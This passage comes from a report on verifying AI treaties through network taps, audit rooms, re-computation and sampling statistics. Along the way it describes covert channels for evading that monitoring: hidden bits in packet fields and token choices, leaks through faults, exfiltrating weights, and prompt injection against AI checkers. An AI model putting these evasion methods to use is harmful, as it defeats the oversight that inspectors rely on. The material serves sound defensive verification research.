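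The host can block this with a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light. The new light comes from the host's own laser and leaves in batches or at random times, so it carries none of the original variations. The inspecting party then needs to check that the relay hasn't altered the hashes, so a second splitter after the relay sends a copy back to the tap for comparison.

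A one-way link works on a similar principle. Only the sending end has a laser, only the receiving end has a light detector, and an optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The host can add splitters to check for light going the wrong way. The inspecting party can send the records it chooses into the audit room over such a link, but its cluster cannot use the link to send anything out.

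The host could hide messages in its own traffic too. Each packet carries an address label with several numbers that computers normally choose at random, and the host could choose them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite these numbers using a device called an *active warden*. If either side picked the replacements, it could hide its own messages in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the warden combines them digit by digit. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random, and both sides can use splitters to check that the warden used it.

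Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which the inspecting party may not be able to make. Cankaya proposes giving an untrusted chip the question and the weights but withholding the recorded answer. A much simpler computer that the inspecting party trusts then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the recorded answer. A Chinese inspectorate could therefore do its heavy calculations on NVIDIA hardware without having to trust NVIDIA. The method could still fail if the host had both corrupted the chip and found a way to hide the expected answer in the question.

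### What a run of clean checks proves

If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The inspecting party sets this chance at 5% to find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean result. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small shares ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So after *n* clean checks, the inspecting party can be 95% confident that the false share is below about 3/*n*.

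| Clean checks | False share is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

At a large data centre, even a small percentage of false records can be a large number. Cankaya describes a data centre with 200,000 accelerators that answer 17 billion requests a day. A thousand clean checks would still be consistent with up to 51 million false records among that day's requests. If every request took the same amount of work, 51 million would equal the daily output of 600 accelerators.

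Repeating the audit helps catch a host that cheats steadily. If the host falsified 0.1% of its records every day, 1,000 daily checks would have a 63% chance of catching it on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. Repeated checks would help little in catching a single hour of forbidden use.

The 3/*n* rule also depends on three conditions. Every answer has to pass a tap, because work that produces no commitment can't appear in the sample. The host has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspecting party will choose. And the inspecting party has to choose at random from all the traffic. If it used the manifest to check only "customer answers", the result would apply only to records that the host had labelled that way.

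A record that the host cannot produce must count as a failed check, because otherwise the host could hide incriminating records by claiming to have lost them. One failure in 1,000 checks raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 0.30% to about 0.47%, even if the host lost the record by accident.

The rule also holds only if a check never misses a false record. If a check recognised a false record only half the time, 1,000 clean checks would give a limit of 0.6%. Checks on which model produced an answer could be almost infallible, because the clusters compare exact results. But deciding whether a customer was preparing a fraud takes judgement, and Cankaya would leave much of that to AI programs, which customers might mislead with instructions hidden in their messages.

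### Answers that do not reproduce exactly

Re-computation works best if the same question always gives the same answer, and on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. An AI chip may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling together. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

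The inspecting party could accept answers that nearly match, but a dishonest host could then hide a message in its choice of acceptable words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with a good statistical check, each *token* (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the host could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to move a secretly trained one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the host controls all the answers, but the leak is far larger than the others they consider.

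Exact reproduction would close the gap. To achieve it, the host has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the software divided the model among the chips
- the versions of the software
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment while the model serves customers, and it is a single number. Cankaya argues that the audit room could then repeat the original arithmetic step by step, even on different hardware, and has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The demonstration program is slow because nobody has optimised it.

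Developers have their own reasons to want reproducible results. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes one of its large models give the same answer whatever the batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. If other developers adopted such software, the inspecting party would have less reason to accept near matches.

### Faults that might be excuses

An audit can go wrong in three ways. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed. If the re-computed answer differs from the recorded one, the host may have lied about the model or the conditions, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters produce different results, the room releases nothing and the parties have to investigate.

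A stray particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the inspecting party can't identify the cause from a mismatch alone. Cankaya notes that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting party treated every bug as a violation. But a host that can blame mismatches on malfunctions has less to fear from an audit.

Suppose honest equipment produces one mismatch in 10,000 checks. At 1,000 checks a day, the inspecting party would see about three a month. A host that falsified another 0.01% of its records would double this to six. But an honest host would also have six or more mismatches in about one month out of twelve, so a single month's count would not be enough to tell whether a host was falsifying records.

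Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn how often innocent faults occur and what causes them. The parties would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more to investigators, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The draft doesn't specify these steps, which would probably be among the hardest parts of the agreement to negotiate because the last one might require the host to show somebody the records.

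Either side can also use faults to send messages. A host could stop an answer at a chosen word and blame a broken chip. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's published figures, which imply one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours of accelerator use, or about 96 a day among 200,000 accelerators. If an answer can stop at any of 8,000 places, each failure can carry about 13 bits, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in total. That is enough for a short message, but sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would take millions of years.

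The inspecting party could leak information from the audit room, where its cluster handles the weights and customers' messages. If the cluster deliberately gave a wrong verdict, the room would release nothing, and the missing output would convey one bit. Even a few bits leaked from this room could matter, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

### Work that never passes the tap

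Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared data centres. This is the most serious limit on any sampling result, because clean checks at a declared site, however many, provide no evidence about a secret one.

Inside a declared site, a host could try to get data past the tap by radio, power lines, sound or heat. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to stop every bit, and would aim to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second with jammers, filters and enclosures. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

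The tap doesn't prevent secret work whose results stay in the building. The inspecting party could limit this by asking the host to account for all its chip-hours, as Scher and Thiergart also propose.

Cankaya also suggests that the inspecting party fill the chips' memory with random data and then demand pieces of it at short notice. If the data leaves no room for anything else, the machine cannot be holding a secret model. A host might fetch the requested pieces from another machine, but that takes 1 to 2 millionths of a second, compared with about a tenth of a millionth for local memory. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated such timing over a network. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would also interrupt their work for tens of minutes.

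Training is harder to monitor than serving. A few hundred accelerators can often serve a model by themselves, so a tap around that group has to handle only questions, answers and files. A large training run spreads across many such groups, which exchange far more data. The inspecting party would have to either draw the perimeter around the whole cluster or find a way to sample the very fast links inside it.

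### What it would cost

Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and would prefer less than 1%. For $5 billion of chips and servers, the system would have to cost less than $500 million, and preferably less than $50 million. These are design requirements, and nobody has yet shown that a complete system could meet them.

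The re-computation should take little computing power. In Cankaya's example, 10,000 checks a day would repeat fewer than one request in a million. Storage is a larger task. If the data centre sent out 400 million tokens a second, each in its own 200-byte wrapper, the host would have to keep or be able to reproduce about 7 petabytes a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible fraction of a modern data centre's cost.

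They also expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in only a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the labour. When they published their design in June 2026, they had tested the traffic-cleaning stage only in a software simulation. It handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Specialised hardware is much faster, and stock exchanges already tap their networks. Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 devices to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange.

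However, the exchange doesn't have to worry that its recording equipment might serve a foreign government. Much of the cost of an AI system would probably come from guards, inspections and protection against hidden signals. Factories make the best existing power-line filters in small numbers and largely by hand, so a government could not quickly fit them to every data centre.

### Other designs, and what both sides have to trust

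Baker and colleagues would use devices that both sides have vetted, and would combine six layers of verification in case any one method fails. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the inspecting party's own intelligence. Both sides have to trust the vetting to some extent, but a hidden flaw in one device would not necessarily make the whole arrangement fail.

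The layers help more if they fail independently. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would expose it 98% of the time. But the host controls the building that contains the three technical layers, and if a single trick defeated all three, the chance would fall to 87.5%. The human layers are useful because hardware tampering can't defeat them, though a government can intimidate its own engineers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies still need building or serious testing.

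Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose moving the re-computation to a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard together. Neither side would see the data inside. The host would supply its records, and the inspecting party would supply its tests, which could also stay secret. Both would learn the result, and the centre would then delete the host's data.

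The host's own data centre could produce the necessary commitments in two ways. The chips could attest to the work they had done, but both sides would have to trust the chip maker. Alternatively, network equipment could hash the traffic, but both sides would have to trust that equipment and the inspections that showed no other connection existed. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods, because a single flaw would be less likely to defeat both. They think the parties could make the network devices together in older chip factories, since they don't need the most advanced circuits.

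Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Cankaya's design avoids the need for it by letting each side bring its own. The host has to choose between two risks. With the neutral centre, it must send its encrypted weights to another country, where they depend on equipment that each side only partly controls. The on-site room keeps the weights at home but puts a rival's computers next to them. A host that feared a sudden end to the agreement might prefer the room, because it could seal the door and keep everything inside.

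Harack and colleagues warn that their method is not enough for models that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model can send and receive hidden data through those tools. This limitation is serious because AI agents now routinely use the web. Recording every page an agent receives would make it possible to repeat the agent's work in the audit room, but inspectors could not easily tell whether a page contained instructions from the host.

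They also have a speculative proposal for military data centres whose location is secret. The two sides would inspect a shipping container full of AI chips, seal it and let the host take it anywhere. If the container lost contact for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the host would have to bring it back for inspection. This would address fears like Iran's that inspection data will guide an air strike, but the container's sensors could still reveal its location. An inspecting party might cause a small earth tremor and use the time at which the sensors recorded it to work out how far away the container was.

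*Zero-knowledge proofs* would remove the need for any shared room, because the host could prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Both sides would have to trust the published mathematics and the software that checks the proof, and they would still need taps to establish which records exist. The method has been too slow for routine use. One system took 803 seconds on a single accelerator to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

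Sampling reduces that obstacle. Cankaya calculates that 100 of a fleet's 200,000 accelerators could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to limit the false share to 0.028%. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 accelerators to achieve the same result, if the computation required keeps growing as it has in tests. But standard versions of these proofs reveal the model's architecture, which developers guard closely, and nobody has yet reproduced the chips' exact rounding inside a proof. Cankaya treats the proofs as a second choice until they improve.

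*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments need not choose one design. The paper, written by American, Chinese and European researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Oversight requires trust in the people and institutions that carry it out, proofs require trust in mathematics and complete records, and infrastructure requires trust in devices and those who guard them. Shih and colleagues also want the United States and China to develop the methods through research that both trust, much as Britain and Norway did for verifying warheads.

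### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

The first practical systems will probably address one claim at a time. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how to verify AI development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by co-organiser FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running appeared feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A developer might itself want such proof, to detect tampering by an employee. But many of the approaches discussed at the meeting were not ready for large-scale use.

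Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is one of two companies that have begun building parts of the system. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The re-computation method, DiFR, accepts small numerical differences and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced them. The pilot is under way, and Amodo has reported no results from it. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory.

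Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project in which Lucid is fitting instruments to two servers that a government-funded research institute continues to use. Each server has eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators. The instruments should show where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. A small security board starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the loaded model, and a special network card limits traffic and records measurements of it, but not its contents. Another computer compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

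Lucid builds the instruments, and the institute's security team tries to defeat them. The team writes its own test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the parties have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The attacks include forging attestations, falsifying power readings and replacing firmware. This division of roles is realistic because in a real inspection, too, the attacker would be the party hosting the servers, though a state would have far more money and time than the institute's team.

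The project is due to last 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid's targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and estimating computing work from power use to within 10%. On 16 accelerators, a 10% error is less than the work of two chips. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the same error could hide the work of 10,000 if it always favoured the host.

Lucid's instruments rely on attestation and on devices that Lucid itself designs, so they don't test whether two rivals could each monitor the other's equipment, as Cankaya proposes. Lucid also plans to build re-computation systems for its partners' clusters. According to Lucid, Amodo's review of the field found good progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the re-computation servers, the correct installation of taps and physical security "not on track". Nobody had begun attacking a re-computation system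 to test its security. Lucid says scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem and does not consider its system strong enough for a treaty.
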